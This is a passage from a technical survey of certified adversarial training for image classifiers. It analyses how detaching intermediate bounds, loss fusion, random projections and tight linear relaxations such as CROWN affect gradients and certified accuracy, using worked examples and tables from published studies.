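The cancellation assumes that z* lies inside the interval, which CROWN-IBP does not guarantee. Suppose one neuron has the interval [−1, 2] and a lower slope of 1, and the next neuron receives 1 − h, where h is the first neuron's output. IBP puts h between 0 and 2, so 1 − h is between −1 and 1. But the lower line allows h to be as low as −1, which no ReLU can output, and the second neuron's input can then reach 2. At that input, its λ is 1.5 and the derivative with respect to l changes from negative to positive. A fixed lower slope of 0 prevents this because every relaxed value then stays within its IBP interval. Ordinary CROWN also avoids it because its intermediate bounds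 account for the same lines.

When λ lies between 0 and 1, widening the interval can only raise the upper line and loosen the bound, so the terms that detaching removes push towards narrower intervals. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on linear relaxations over-regularises a network because the optimiser tightens the bounds by shrinking the weights. If so, detaching might help by removing some of that pressure. But they also attribute the success of CROWN-IBP to the network gradually learning weights that make the IBP bounds tight before IBP takes over the loss. While the loss uses only the linear bound, the terms that detaching removes are its only link to the IBP intervals, so detaching might leave the network less prepared for the switch. Both effects are plausible, and the algebra does not determine which is larger.

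### A single neuron

A neuron z = wx + b, with x between 0.5 and 1.5, w = 1 and b = −1, has bounds l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so the upper line of its ReLU relaxation has slope s = 0.5. This line is highest at x = 1.5, where it meets the ReLU, so the upper bound on ReLU(z) is u = 1.5w + b. The gradient of this bound with respect to (w, b) is (1.5, 1).

If the program detaches l and u, the line becomes 0.5z + 0.25 with constant coefficients. The gradient is then 0.5 · (1.5, 1) = (0.75, 0.5), which has the right direction but half the size because it is multiplied by the slope. A neuron whose interval is almost entirely negative has a slope near 0 and loses nearly all of this gradient, while one whose interval is almost entirely positive keeps nearly all of it.

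Detaching only the slope s is a different operation. If the code computes the intercept as −s·l and leaves l attached, the bound is s(z − l). Raising b raises z and l by the same amount, so the computed gradient for b is zero. The resulting gradient, (0.5, 0), is about 34 degrees away from the full one.

The same intercept can also be written as −ul/(u − l) or as (1 − s)·u. All three forms have the same value, but they give different gradients once s is a constant:

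| Detached | Intercept in the code | Gradient in (w, b) | Bound after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | any form | (1.5, 1) | 0.175 |
| l and u | any form | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.338 |
| s only | −s·l | (0.5, 0) | 0.425 |
| s only | −ul/(u − l) | (1, 0.5) | 0.300 |
| s only | (1 − s)·u | (1.5, 1) | 0.175 |

When the slope s is detached, writing the line's intercept as (1 − s)·u recovers the full gradient at z* = u, because the line's height there is u whatever the slope. At the lower end of the interval, −s·l is the exact form instead. "The slope is detached" therefore does not fully describe an implementation, because two programs that fit this description can compute different gradients for the same bound.

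Detaching can also produce a nonzero gradient where the full gradient is zero. Suppose other neurons in the layer make x = 0.5 the worst input for the final bound. At that input z = l, where the upper line always has height 0, so small changes to w or b do not change the height. The full gradient is therefore (0, 0), but detaching l and u gives (0.25, 0.5).

### Several neurons at once

With several neurons, the differences between their slopes also change the direction of the update. If we add a second neuron with the same input and weight but a bias of −1.3, its interval is [−0.8, 0.2] and its slope is 0.2. The sum of the two upper bounds has the full gradient (1.5, 1, 1.5, 1) in the four parameters, whereas the detached gradient is (0.75, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The angle between them is about 23 degrees, and the detached update concentrates on the neuron with the larger slope.

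Each neuron in this example has its own parameters, so both bounds still fall. A shared parameter can make the update go the wrong way. Suppose v, which starts at 0, is added to the first neuron's input and subtracted from the second's, and the program tries to lower the first upper bound plus 1.5 times the second:

(0.5 + v) + 1.5 · (0.2 − v) = 0.8 − 0.5v

The true derivative is −0.5, so the program should raise v. With l and u detached, the derivative is 0.5 − 1.5 · 0.2 = 0.2, so the program lowers v. A step size of 0.1 moves v to −0.02 and raises the quantity from 0.80 to 0.81. Weights in earlier layers affect many neurons in this way, so such conflicts can occur in real networks, but how often they occur has to be measured.

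The optimiser can undo some of the change in gradient size. Zhang and colleagues train with Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients. If detaching halved a weight's gradient at every step, Adam would cancel the factor. Adam cannot correct a wrong sign or a gradient that has become zero. It also cannot restore the balance between images, since detaching gives more influence to images on which a neuron's slope is large.

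Detaching the intermediate bounds also changes the balance between the clean and certified parts of the loss, because the clean loss keeps its full gradient. If detaching halved the certified part of the gradient at κ = 0.5, the update would have the same direction as with the full gradient at κ = 2/3. Researchers who compare the two methods at the same κ could therefore mistake a different trade-off between clean and certified accuracy for an effect of the missing gradient path.

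The choice of lower line also affects how tight the bound is. Fast-Lin, an older relaxation, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). Zhu and colleagues note that Wong and Kolter's dual bound, known as the convex adversarial polytope, is the same bound. The equal slopes make it much looser than CROWN on some networks. Zhang and colleagues report that on the IBP-trained MNIST network described earlier, the convex adversarial polytope certified only 2.23% of test images at ε = 0.3, compared with 34.74% for CROWN.

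Equal slopes also make detaching riskier, because the lower line now depends on l and u. In the single-neuron example, the lower line reaches its minimum at x = 0.5, where it equals ul/(u − l) = −0.25. The full gradient of this lower bound is (−0.25, 0), while detaching l and u gives (0.25, 0.5), so the w components have opposite signs. A step of size 0.1 along the detached gradient, meant to raise the bound, lowers it from −0.25 to about −0.251. CROWN's lower slope of 0 or 1 avoids this problem, though switching between the two values can make the bound jump.

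### Time and memory

In CROWN-IBP, detaching saves little computation. The IBP pass takes the equivalent of about two ordinary forward passes, and the backward linear pass takes the equivalent of up to ten when there are ten classes. Differentiating a computation usually takes one to two times as long as running it. By this count, skipping the gradient of the IBP pass would reduce the computation in a training step by roughly a tenth. Even this saving disappears once the loss includes the IBP bound, because training then requires the gradient of the same intervals. The main reason to detach would be a better optimisation path, if detaching provides one.

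Ordinary CROWN is different because nearly all its computation goes into the intermediate bounds. It runs a separate backward pass for each hidden layer, and each pass creates one matrix for every layer it crosses. In a network with seven layers and 1,000 neurons in the input and in each hidden layer, these passes create about 20 matrices with a million entries each, which take up 80 MB per image in single precision. Automatic differentiation has to keep these matrices until the backward stage unless the gradient path is detached, in which case the program can discard each matrix as soon as it has computed the next.

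Detaching would also remove nearly all of the backward stage, cutting computing time by between half and two thirds. But it would not reduce the forward computation, so a CROWN training step would still take thousands of times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. These figures are estimates from operation counts, and actual running time also depends on how well the program uses the hardware.

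### What the papers establish

Zhang and colleagues do not say which gradient paths their CROWN-IBP programs keep, but they released implementations in both TensorFlow and PyTorch, so readers can check the code. Zhu and colleagues built on the released code for the convex adversarial polytope and for CROWN-IBP. They do not describe its gradient paths either, and presumably inherited them.

Zhang and colleagues report one comparison that comes close to testing whether detaching matters. They trained their best CIFAR-10 models on TPUs, Google's specialised processors, using the code base of Gowal and colleagues, and again on graphics processors using a separate implementation. The share of uncertified test images at ε = 2/255 was 46.03% on TPUs and 45.50% on graphics processors. At ε = 8/255, it was 66.94% and 67.11%, respectively. If the two implementations kept different gradient paths, this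 close agreement would suggest that the choice matters little; otherwise, it is not evidence about detaching.

Published method names are ambiguous, which is another reason to read the code. The method that Mao and colleagues call CROWN-IBP is a later variant with loss fusion, which computes a different bound. They also say that the batch normalisation errors they found in earlier implementations may be detectable only by reading the code carefully. Detached bounds are similarly hard to notice, because the program runs normally and every certificate remains valid.

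An ablation that isolates the effect of detaching would train the same network with the same bounds, schedule and random seeds, and change only whether l and u are attached. It would report training time, memory and certified accuracy for each version. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report such an experiment. Comparisons between CROWN-IBP, IBP and the convex adversarial polytope cannot replace it, because these methods use different bounds.

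Two runs of nominally the same method can differ by several percentage points. Zhu and colleagues retrained CROWN-IBP on ten small MNIST architectures that Zhang and colleagues had used, at ε = 0.3 but with a somewhat different schedule. The average share of uncertified images rose from 11.7% to 15.26% on one architecture and fell from 16.1% to 13.78% on another. Someone comparing a codebase that keeps the path attached with one that detaches it could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of detaching.

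Repeated runs are also necessary, because a single pair of runs could not reliably detect an effect of half a point. Zhang and colleagues ran each architecture five times and found standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.6 percentage points at this radius. One architecture in the study by Zhu and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 1 point.

Tuning also complicates an ablation of detaching. Kaulen and colleagues searched jointly over settings such as the learning rate, κ, β and the length of the ramp-up, and for most of the methods they studied found configurations that beat earlier published results on both clean and certified accuracy. Detaching can act like a change in κ, so a fair ablation should retune at least κ for each version.

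### IBP intervals in place of CROWN intervals

The main saving in CROWN-IBP comes from computing the intermediate bounds with IBP, which changes the bound's value. For a network with L layers, n neurons in the input and in each hidden layer, and n_L outputs, Zhang and colleagues give these costs per image:

- ordinary forward pass: O(Ln²)
- CROWN: O(Ln²(Ln + n_L))
- CROWN-IBP: O(Ln²·n_L)

Ignoring constants, CROWN costs (Ln + n_L)/n_L times as much as CROWN-IBP. For the seven-layer example with ten outputs, this ratio is 701.

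CROWN-IBP has two further advantages that these formulas do not show. It needs only the lower bound on each margin, which takes half the work of computing both bounds. It also starts its backward pass from the small matrix that defines the margins, so it can handle convolutional layers with an efficient standard operation. Ordinary CROWN has to combine one convolutional layer with another, and graphics processors have no equally efficient routine for that.

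Zhang and colleagues timed complete training runs on a single graphics processor. The times are in seconds, and the convex adversarial polytope already uses the random projections described below:

| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Convex adversarial polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest MNIST network | 245 | 371 | 1,708 |
| Wide MNIST network | 1,032 | 3,649 | 160,794 |
| Seven-layer CIFAR-10 network | 1,407 | 4,137 | 51,145 |

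On the wide MNIST network, the convex adversarial polytope took almost 45 hours, while CROWN-IBP took about one. In a separate comparison on a small network, the polytope used four times as much memory. CROWN-IBP's disadvantage against IBP is smaller than the formula suggests, partly because the program computes the linear bound only during the ramp-up.

Zhu and colleagues explain why CROWN takes more computation than Fast-Lin. In Fast-Lin the upper and lower lines have the same slope, so one matrix product works for every neuron in a layer. In CROWN the choice of line depends on the neuron being bounded, so each neuron needs its own product. When IBP supplies the intermediate bounds, both relaxations have the same complexity, and Zhu and colleagues consider CROWN the better choice.

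IBP intervals are usually wider than CROWN's, so they usually give a looser margin bound. If the program keeps every path attached, it still computes the exact gradient of this looser bound wherever a derivative exists, and the terms through l and u run through the two-input IBP network. In ordinary CROWN, each intermediate bound depends on the relaxation lines of earlier neurons, which depend on those neurons' own intermediate bounds. Detaching one layer's bounds in CROWN therefore stops gradients from flowing through them to all the earlier relaxations used to compute them.

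### Loss fusion

Loss fusion removes the factor n_L, the number of classes. The cross-entropy loss at an input is log S, where

S = Σ_i exp(−m_i)

and m_i is the margin against class i. The true class has a margin of zero and contributes 1. The original CROWN-IBP bounds every margin separately and puts the results into this formula. Loss fusion treats S as the network's only output instead. It places a straight line above each exponential, over the interval that IBP gives for that margin, and bounds S with a single backward pass. As Mao and colleagues note, this divides the asymptotic cost by the number of classes, while the original method cannot scale to datasets with many classes, such as TinyImageNet.

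The fused loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but it can be larger or smaller than the loss computed from separate bounds. Replacing the exponential with a line above it makes the fused loss looser. Using a single worst input for all classes makes it tighter, because separate bounds can combine a different worst input for each class.

The toy network from the first section has only two classes, so it shows only the loosening. IBP bounds its margin between −0.5 and 2.5, while the linear relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.5, so the original CROWN-IBP loss is log(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.47. Loss fusion bounds exp(−m) from above with the line joining its points at m = −0.5 and m = 2.5. At m = 0.5 the line's height is 1.13, so the fused loss is log(1 + 1.13) = 0.75. The plain IBP loss is 0.97.

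The gradient changes more than the value does. The line above the exponential depends on the IBP interval of the margin, which adds another path from the weights to the loss. For the weight w = 2 in the toy network, the derivatives are:

| Loss | Full derivative | Intermediate bounds detached |
|---|---|---|
| Original CROWN-IBP | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| With loss fusion | 0.60 | 0.16 |

Detaching keeps two thirds of the derivative in the original method but only 27% with loss fusion. It also saves more computation with loss fusion, because the fused linear pass takes about as many operations as one forward pass, and the IBP pass about as many as two. Detaching would then save at least a third of the operations in a training step, as long as no separate IBP loss needs the same gradients. Results about detaching in the original CROWN-IBP therefore may not hold for a library that uses loss fusion,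 such as the one by Mao and colleagues.

### Random projections

In 2018, Wong and colleagues introduced random projections to estimate the intermediate bounds of the convex adversarial polytope with less computation. Under the relaxation, each hidden neuron is a linear function of the input plus terms from earlier unstable neurons. When an adversary can change every pixel by up to ε, the input adds ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients to the radius of the neuron's interval. The program obtains these coefficients by passing an identity matrix, with one column for each input dimension, through the relaxed network. Zhu and colleagues note that this can make the effective batch thousands of times larger than usual.

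The projection replaces the identity matrix with a random matrix that has far fewer columns. Zhang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both use 50 columns in their experiments, compared with 3,072 for the identity matrix on a CIFAR-10 image, a reduction by a factor of about 61. The random entries come from a Cauchy distribution. If r is a vector of independent standard Cauchy numbers and c is the vector of coefficients, the median of |c · r| equals the sum of the absolute values of c's entries. The median over the 50 columns therefore estimates the sum that the program needs.

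This estimate can be too low, which makes the interval too narrow. The final bound is then not guaranteed to hold, unlike the bounds of CROWN-IBP and loss fusion. A certificate for the finished network has to use the exact sum or add a suitable safety margin.

The estimate also makes the gradient noisy. The exact derivative of a sum of absolute values with respect to each coefficient is +1 or −1, depending on the coefficient's sign. Most libraries differentiate a median through the single entry that attains it, so the program would use the random numbers from just one column. For c = (1, 1) and many columns, a direct calculation shows that each entry of this gradient has the correct average, 1, but a standard deviation of about 1.4, and about one entry in five has the wrong sign. More columns improve the estimate of the sum but do not reduce this noise, because the gradient still comes from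 one column. Averaging over images and training steps can reduce it.

Detaching the intermediate bounds would remove this source of noise, but also the useful signal in the same path. Detaching may therefore be easier to justify with random projections than with exact bounds.

Zhu and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with and without projections. At ε = 0.3, the exact version left 31.25% of test images uncertified and misclassified 7.88% of clean images, while the projected version left 42.7% uncertified and misclassified 15.93%. The experiment changed the bounds and their gradients together, so it does not show how much of this large loss of accuracy came from noisy gradients. At ε = 0.1, the published results for both versions are 4.47% uncertified and 1.19% misclassified, though their PGD error rates differ (2.4% and 3.3%). An exact tie on both measures would be surprising, so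 one pair of numbers may be a copying error.

The same study gives a further sign that noisy intermediate bounds interfere with training. Zhu and colleagues add two penalties to the loss to encourage a tight relaxation. For both, they run the input that minimises the relaxed bound through the real network. The first penalises the gap between the real margin and the bound. The second penalises each unstable neuron's distance from the nearest point where the chosen line touches the ReLU, which is either end of the interval for the upper line and zero for the lower line. The second penalty uses l and u directly, so errors in the intermediate bounds affect it as well.

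At ε = 0.3, the penalties reduced the share of uncertified images by a relative 5.1% with exact bounds (from 31.25% to 29.65%) and 3.1% with projections (from 42.7% to 41.36%). At ε = 0.1, the reductions were 18% and 3.4%, though the doubtful baseline makes that comparison less reliable. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the exact version's better estimates of the intermediate bounds.

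## When the exact gradient misleads

A gradient gives the loss's rate of change at the current weights, but a training step moves the weights a finite distance. If the loss jumps or bends sharply over that distance, the step can increase the loss even when every derivative is correct and no gradient path is left out. Losses built from tight linear relaxations have this problem, which may explain why training with them often produces less robust networks than training with IBP.

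### Tighter bounds, less robust networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained copies of a small MNIST network, with one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, using five different bounds at ε = 0.3. They certified each copy with the bound used in its loss.

DeepZ, which is equivalent to Fast-Lin and the convex adversarial polytope, bounds a ReLU between two parallel lines. hBox bounds the output of an unstable neuron by the interval from 0 to u, as IBP does, but keeps exact linear expressions for affine layers and stable neurons, so terms that share an input can cancel.

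To measure tightness, Jovanović and colleagues used each bound to verify an ordinarily trained network at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07, then took the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The following subsections explain the properties in the last two columns of the table.

| Bound in the loss | Tightness | Certified accuracy | Continuous | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
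| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | 1 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | 1 |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | high |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | high |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | high |

The loosest bound produced the most robust network, a pattern known as the paradox of certified training. It is a paradox because hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies, on any network. Applied to the best possible IBP network, hBox would reach at least the same certified accuracy, so the best possible hBox network must be at least as good. Yet training with hBox produced a worse network. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient-based training finds worse weights for the tighter bounds. But their theorem compares the highest attainable certified accuracy, while training minimises cross-entropy on the training images, so part of the gap could come from the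 choice of loss or from generalisation.

The choice of verifier does not explain the gap either. When Jovanović and colleagues certified the DeepZ-trained network with CROWN, its certified accuracy rose to 74.0%, above the 70.2% of the network trained on CROWN itself. (This reading assumes that the CROWN and DeepZ columns in their appendix are swapped, as a comparison with their main results suggests.)

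Repeated runs were feasible only for IBP. Its certified accuracy averaged 86.1% over ten random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.56 points, so its lead of more than ten points over the three linear relaxations is unlikely to be noise. The evidence from a five-layer fully connected network is weaker, because the 74.0% reported for IBP is the best of ten seeds with a mean of 70.7%, while a single run of CROWN-IBP with β = 1 reached 70.5%. With a doubled learning rate, CROWN-IBP led IBP by 70.3% to 61.1%.

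The paradox also depends on the radius, and Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that it rarely appears at radii as small as ε = 0.1. At that radius, the fully connected network reached 92.5% with DeepZ, 91.6% with CROWN and 89.5% with IBP.

### A lower slope that switches

Their smallest example of a misleading gradient has one input x between −1 and 1. Two identical hidden neurons each receive x + w, where w is the only parameter, and output h₁ and h₂ after the ReLU. The network's two outputs are h₁ + 1 and h₂ − h₁.

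When CROWN computes a lower bound on h₁ + 1 for w between −1 and 1, the first neuron's interval is [w − 1, w + 1].

- If w ≤ 0, the interval reaches at least as far below zero as above it, so CROWN sets the lower slope to 0. Then h₁ ≥ 0, and the bound is 1.
- If w > 0, CROWN sets the lower slope to 1. Then h₁ ≥ x + w, which can be as low as w − 1, and the bound is w.

As w passes zero, the bound drops from 1 to 0. The true minimum is 1 on both sides, because h₁ is always 0 at x = −1, so the drop comes entirely from the relaxation. The bound's derivative is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. As with the single ReLU in the first section, neither derivative reflects the drop.

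A made-up extension shows how this can trap an optimiser. Suppose the rest of the network adds −2|w − 0.1| to the bound, and the training objective is to maximise the sum. At w = −0.1 the sum is 0.6, and the gradient points right. The sum rises towards 0.8 as w approaches zero, then drops to about −0.2 when a step carries w just past zero. From there the gradient leads to a local maximum at w = 0.1, where the sum is only 0.1. Small steps can't escape it.

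With hBox, the gradient can point away from the better solution. For w between −1 and 1, both neurons are unstable, and hBox combines the smallest h₂ with the largest h₁, which gives a lower bound of −1 − w on h₂ − h₁. At w = 1 both neurons become stable, so hBox uses their exact expressions, which cancel, and the bound jumps from −2 to 0. But the derivative just before the jump is −1, so an optimiser maximising the bound lowers w and moves away from the jump. IBP's bound reaches −2 at w = 1 and stays there, so it is looser but continuous.

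Jovanović and colleagues prove that IBP and DeepZ are always continuous in the weights. IBP uses only addition, multiplication and ReLUs, which are all continuous. In DeepZ, both bounding lines have the slope u/(u − l), which approaches 1 as l rises to zero and 0 as u falls to zero. The two lines therefore merge into the exact expression just as the neuron becomes stable.

Jovanović and colleagues looked for jumps during training by evaluating the loss at 500 points along the gradient direction for each of 100 images. They counted a jump wherever one change in the loss was more than ten times as large as both neighbouring changes, plus a small constant. With hBox, most jumps occurred at the start of training, when many neurons were switching between stable and unstable. CROWN had more jumps later, because a larger share of neurons stayed unstable. Networks trained on CROWN or hBox ended up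 with few jumps but still performed badly. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that jumps earlier in training had caused the damage, but they did not test this directly.

### How sensitivity grows with width and depth

DeepZ's bounds have no jumps, so something else must explain its poor result. Jovanović and colleagues propose sensitivity, which measures how complicated a bound can become as a function of the weights. They shift the first layer's weights by δ in the gradient direction, keep all other weights fixed, and write each neuron's bounds as functions of δ. A relaxation has sensitivity N if its output bounds are ratios of polynomials in δ of degree at most N.

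In IBP, the first layer's limits are linear in δ. Each later affine layer sums limits with constant weights, so they stay linear, and each ReLU either keeps a limit or replaces it with zero. IBP's sensitivity is therefore 1 at any width and depth, and the bound is piecewise linear in δ. By the same argument, hBox also has a sensitivity of 1.

In DeepZ, the slope u/(u − l) makes the degree grow. With M neurons in every layer, the calculation runs as follows:

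1. At the first ReLU, u and l are linear in δ, so the slope is a fraction of degree 1. It multiplies the neuron's input, which also has degree 1, and the product has degree 2.
2. The next affine layer adds up M such fractions. Their denominators differ, so bringing them to a common denominator raises the degree to as much as 2M.
3. At the next ReLU, u and l are fractions of degree N = 2M with different denominators. The slope then has degree up to 2N, and multiplying it by the input gives 3N.
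4. The affine layer after it multiplies the degree by M again.

Every further pair of a ReLU and an affine layer repeats steps 3 and 4, which multiplies the degree by 3M. After B further pairs, the sensitivity is

2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹

With DeepZ, a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has a B of 1 and a sensitivity of 60,000. CROWN has the same sensitivity because it uses the same upper line. CROWN-IBP takes its intermediate bounds from IBP, and these stay linear in δ. Every slope therefore has degree 1, and a ReLU adds 1 to the degree instead of tripling it as in DeepZ. This reduces the sensitivity of the same network to 20,100.

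Rational functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. Jovanović and colleagues show this on a tiny network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons. DeepZ gave a tighter bound than IBP at every δ, but gradient descent stopped at a poor local optimum with DeepZ and reached a better value with IBP. They sampled several random networks and picked the clearest example, so the result shows only that this can happen.

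Sensitivity is a weaker explanation than discontinuity. The degrees given for DeepZ, CROWN and CROWN-IBP are upper limits, and a rational function of high degree can still be almost flat, depending on its coefficients. The previous section showed that a small change in l or u moves the upper line's height by no more than the same amount, as long as the neuron's value stays within its interval. The degrees also assume that only the first layer varies. If every layer varied, products of weights would give even the IBP bound a degree equal to the number of affine layers.

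### Attempts to repair the relaxations

Jovanović and colleagues tried to remove the unfavourable properties one at a time. They combined possible upper and lower lines for active, inactive and unstable neurons, and discarded combinations that were invalid or clearly worse than another.

The simplest repair for CROWN is to keep the lower slope constant, which removes the switch at u = |l|. But if the slope is always 0, the lower line jumps when l reaches zero and the neuron becomes active. If it is always 1, a similar jump occurs at u = 0. Removing these jumps requires a looser line for some stable neurons. With slope 0, the resulting relaxation is still tighter than IBP, but with slope 1 it is extremely loose.

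Another repair replaces the abrupt switch with a gradual change between the two lower lines, which makes the bound continuous but leaves its sensitivity high. A further variant also takes the intermediate bounds from IBP, which reduces sensitivity but makes the bound looser. None of the repaired relaxations produced a more robust network than IBP.

These comparisons change several properties at once. A cleaner experiment uses versions of IBP that Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened. In the continuous version, they widened every interval before a ReLU by ω on each side. In the other version, the widening rises and falls between 0 and ω in a sawtooth pattern with F teeth per unit, so the bound is tighter than the continuous version but jumps at the end of each tooth. With ω = 1 on the convolutional MNIST network, the average certified accuracies over four seeds were:

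| Version | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Continuous | 80.0% |
| Sawtooth, F = 1 | 81.8% |
| Sawtooth, F = 100 | 79.9% |
| Sawtooth, F = 300 | 79.0% |
| Sawtooth, F = 1,000 | 57.0% |

The sawtooth versions are about equally tight, so the decline must come from the jumps and their effect on the gradient. Along one tooth, the widened limit changes 1 + ωF times as fast as the original one, and the jump at the end cancels the excess, so the average slope is 1. A program that directly differentiates the formula for the widened limit omits the jump. For F = 1,000 it computes a slope of 1,001, which is the exact derivative along the tooth but about a thousand times the average slope.

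A few jumps did little harm in this experiment. With F = 1, the benefit of added tightness outweighed the harm from lost continuity. At ω = 0.01, certified accuracy was 86.1% even with 1,000 teeth per unit, compared with 85.4% for the continuous version. The size of the jumps therefore matters as well as their number.

### The smoothness of the linear bound

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, explain the paradox through smoothness, meaning how little the loss and its gradient change from one step to the next. They start from the fact that every linear relaxation ends with a linear function of the input, gᵀx′ + b, that lies above the quantity of interest. Its largest value over all perturbations of size ε is

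gᵀx + ε‖g‖₁ + b

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. IBP fits this form with g = 0, because it replaces each hidden neuron with constants, and the whole bound then sits in b.

Their main theorem limits how much the gradient of the loss can change between two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂. The limit is the average over images of the largest value, over the classes, of

2ε‖∇g‖ + D‖∇g(θ₂) − ∇g(θ₁)‖ + C‖θ₂ − θ₁‖

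∇ denotes derivatives with respect to the weights, D is the greatest length of an input, and C is a constant that depends on the network. For IBP the first two terms vanish, and the third shrinks as the step gets shorter. For other relaxations the first term can stay large no matter how short the step is, because an entry of g may change sign and move the worst input to another corner of the box.

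The theorem assumes that when the weights change, the gradient of b and the output probabilities computed from the bounds change at most proportionally. Jovanović and colleagues object that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP have discontinuous bounds, so they violate this assumption and the theorem cannot explain their results. The assumption is also doubtful for IBP, because its b contains ReLUs and absolute values, so the gradient of b jumps whenever a limit or a weight crosses zero. These jumps are similar to the sign changes in g that count against the other methods in the theorem, but the assumption rules them out for IBP.

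The measurements are stronger evidence than the theorem. In the slides for their paper, Lee and colleagues define three measures of non-smoothness:

- loss variation: how far the loss moves along the negative gradient, up to five times the length of the actual step
- gradient difference: the length of the difference between two successive gradients
- cosine distance: 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two successive gradients

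They applied these measures while training CIFAR-10 networks with a final radius of 8/255. IBP started with the highest training loss, 1.64, compared with 1.20 for CROWN-IBP with β = 1 and 0.85 for the convex adversarial polytope. But its loss varied least throughout training, and it finished with a lower certified error than the other two methods. The polytope's gradients were least stable early in the ramp-up, while CROWN-IBP's were least stable in the middle.

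Lee and colleagues then tested whether a relaxation could be both tight and smooth. They found that CROWN-IBP becomes smoother as more unstable neurons have a lower-bound slope of 0, but setting all of these slopes to 0 makes the bound too loose. Their method therefore chooses the slopes by optimisation. For each batch, it draws random slopes between 0 and 1, takes one signed gradient step to tighten the bound, and clips the result to that range. The step size is at least 1, so each slope ends at 0 or 1. More slopes end at 0 than under CROWN's rule. The intermediate bounds come from IBP.

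The table gives certified accuracies from their own reimplementation of each method, with the smaller of their two networks for CIFAR-10.

| Setting | IBP | CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | Convex adversarial polytope | Optimised slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 89.55% | 83.72% | 52.15% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% | 50.58% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% | 30.30% |
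| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% | 22.13% |

The optimised slopes beat IBP in all four settings, so not every tight relaxation fails as the repairs by Jovanović and colleagues did. The margins at large radii are small, though, and on the larger CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 the method reached 31.56%, less than the 33.06% that Zhang and colleagues obtained by mixing CROWN-IBP with IBP over time. The success is also hard to attribute to one property, because the optimisation changes tightness and smoothness together, and the bound can still jump when a slope switches between 0 and 1.

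### Gaussian loss smoothing

A more direct test leaves the relaxation unchanged and smooths the loss. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss L at weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e),  with e drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Each entry of e is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If L does not grow too fast, the smoothed loss is infinitely differentiable, even where L jumps. Balauca and colleagues also argue that smoothing makes local minima shallower.

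In the switching example, CROWN's bound drops from 1 to 0 at w = 0. Smoothing with σ = 0.1 gives a bound of 0.54 and a derivative of −3.49 at that point, whereas the exact derivatives on the two sides are 0 and 1. An optimiser that follows the smoothed derivative to raise the bound therefore lowers w, moving away from the drop.

Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues use two estimators. The first is PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), which needs no derivatives of L:

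1. Draw random changes e₁, …, eₙ to the weights.
2. Compute the loss at θ + eᵢ and θ − eᵢ for each of them, giving rᵢ⁺ and rᵢ⁻.
3. Average eᵢ(rᵢ⁺ − rᵢ⁻)/(2σ²) over all n pairs to estimate the gradient.
4. Update θ with this estimate, and adjust σ in a similar way from the same losses.

In the example, a pair with e = 0.1 gives bounds of 0.1 and 1, so its estimate is 0.1 · (−0.9)/0.02 = −4.5. The average over many pairs is −3.49, the correct smoothed derivative. But the estimate for a whole network combines only the n random directions, one from each pair. Balauca and colleagues used 128 pairs on networks with thousands of weights, so each update left out most directions in weight space.

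The second estimator, RGS (randomised gradient smoothing), averages the ordinary gradients computed at several randomly changed copies of the weights. Two copies are enough in practice, and each contributes a gradient for every weight. However, the exact derivatives that RGS averages all omit the jumps. In the example, its expected value is 0.5, which has the wrong sign. Balauca and colleagues recognise this limitation and note that in several dimensions RGS may not correspond to minimising any fixed loss. Good results with RGS therefore support the idea that averaging over sharp bends helps, but they cannot show that jumps caused the original difficulty.

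For both estimators, too small a σ smooths the loss too little to remove the local minima, and too large a σ flattens it. On one small network, a plot along a single direction showed a useful effect at σ = 0.00005 and an almost flat loss at 0.0005. But PGPE trained best with σ between 0.001 and 0.01, so such plots are a poor guide for choosing σ.

### Results with the gradient-free estimator

Balauca and colleagues first compared ordinary gradients with PGPE on a network with 5,200 weights for MNIST and 6,800 for CIFAR-10. They certified every network with the same complete verifier, so the results do not depend on how tight the training bound is. They refer to CROWN as DeepPoly, an identical method. Each cell gives certified accuracy with ordinary gradients, then with PGPE.

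| Setting | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.23% → 87.02% | 88.76% → 90.23% | 90.04% → 91.53% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 77.23% → 74.00% | 70.55% → 71.95% | 66.69% → 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 37.69% → 34.09% | 35.75% → 37.51% | 36.72% → 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 25.72% → 21.75% | 22.66% → 21.40% | 22.97% → 22.19% |

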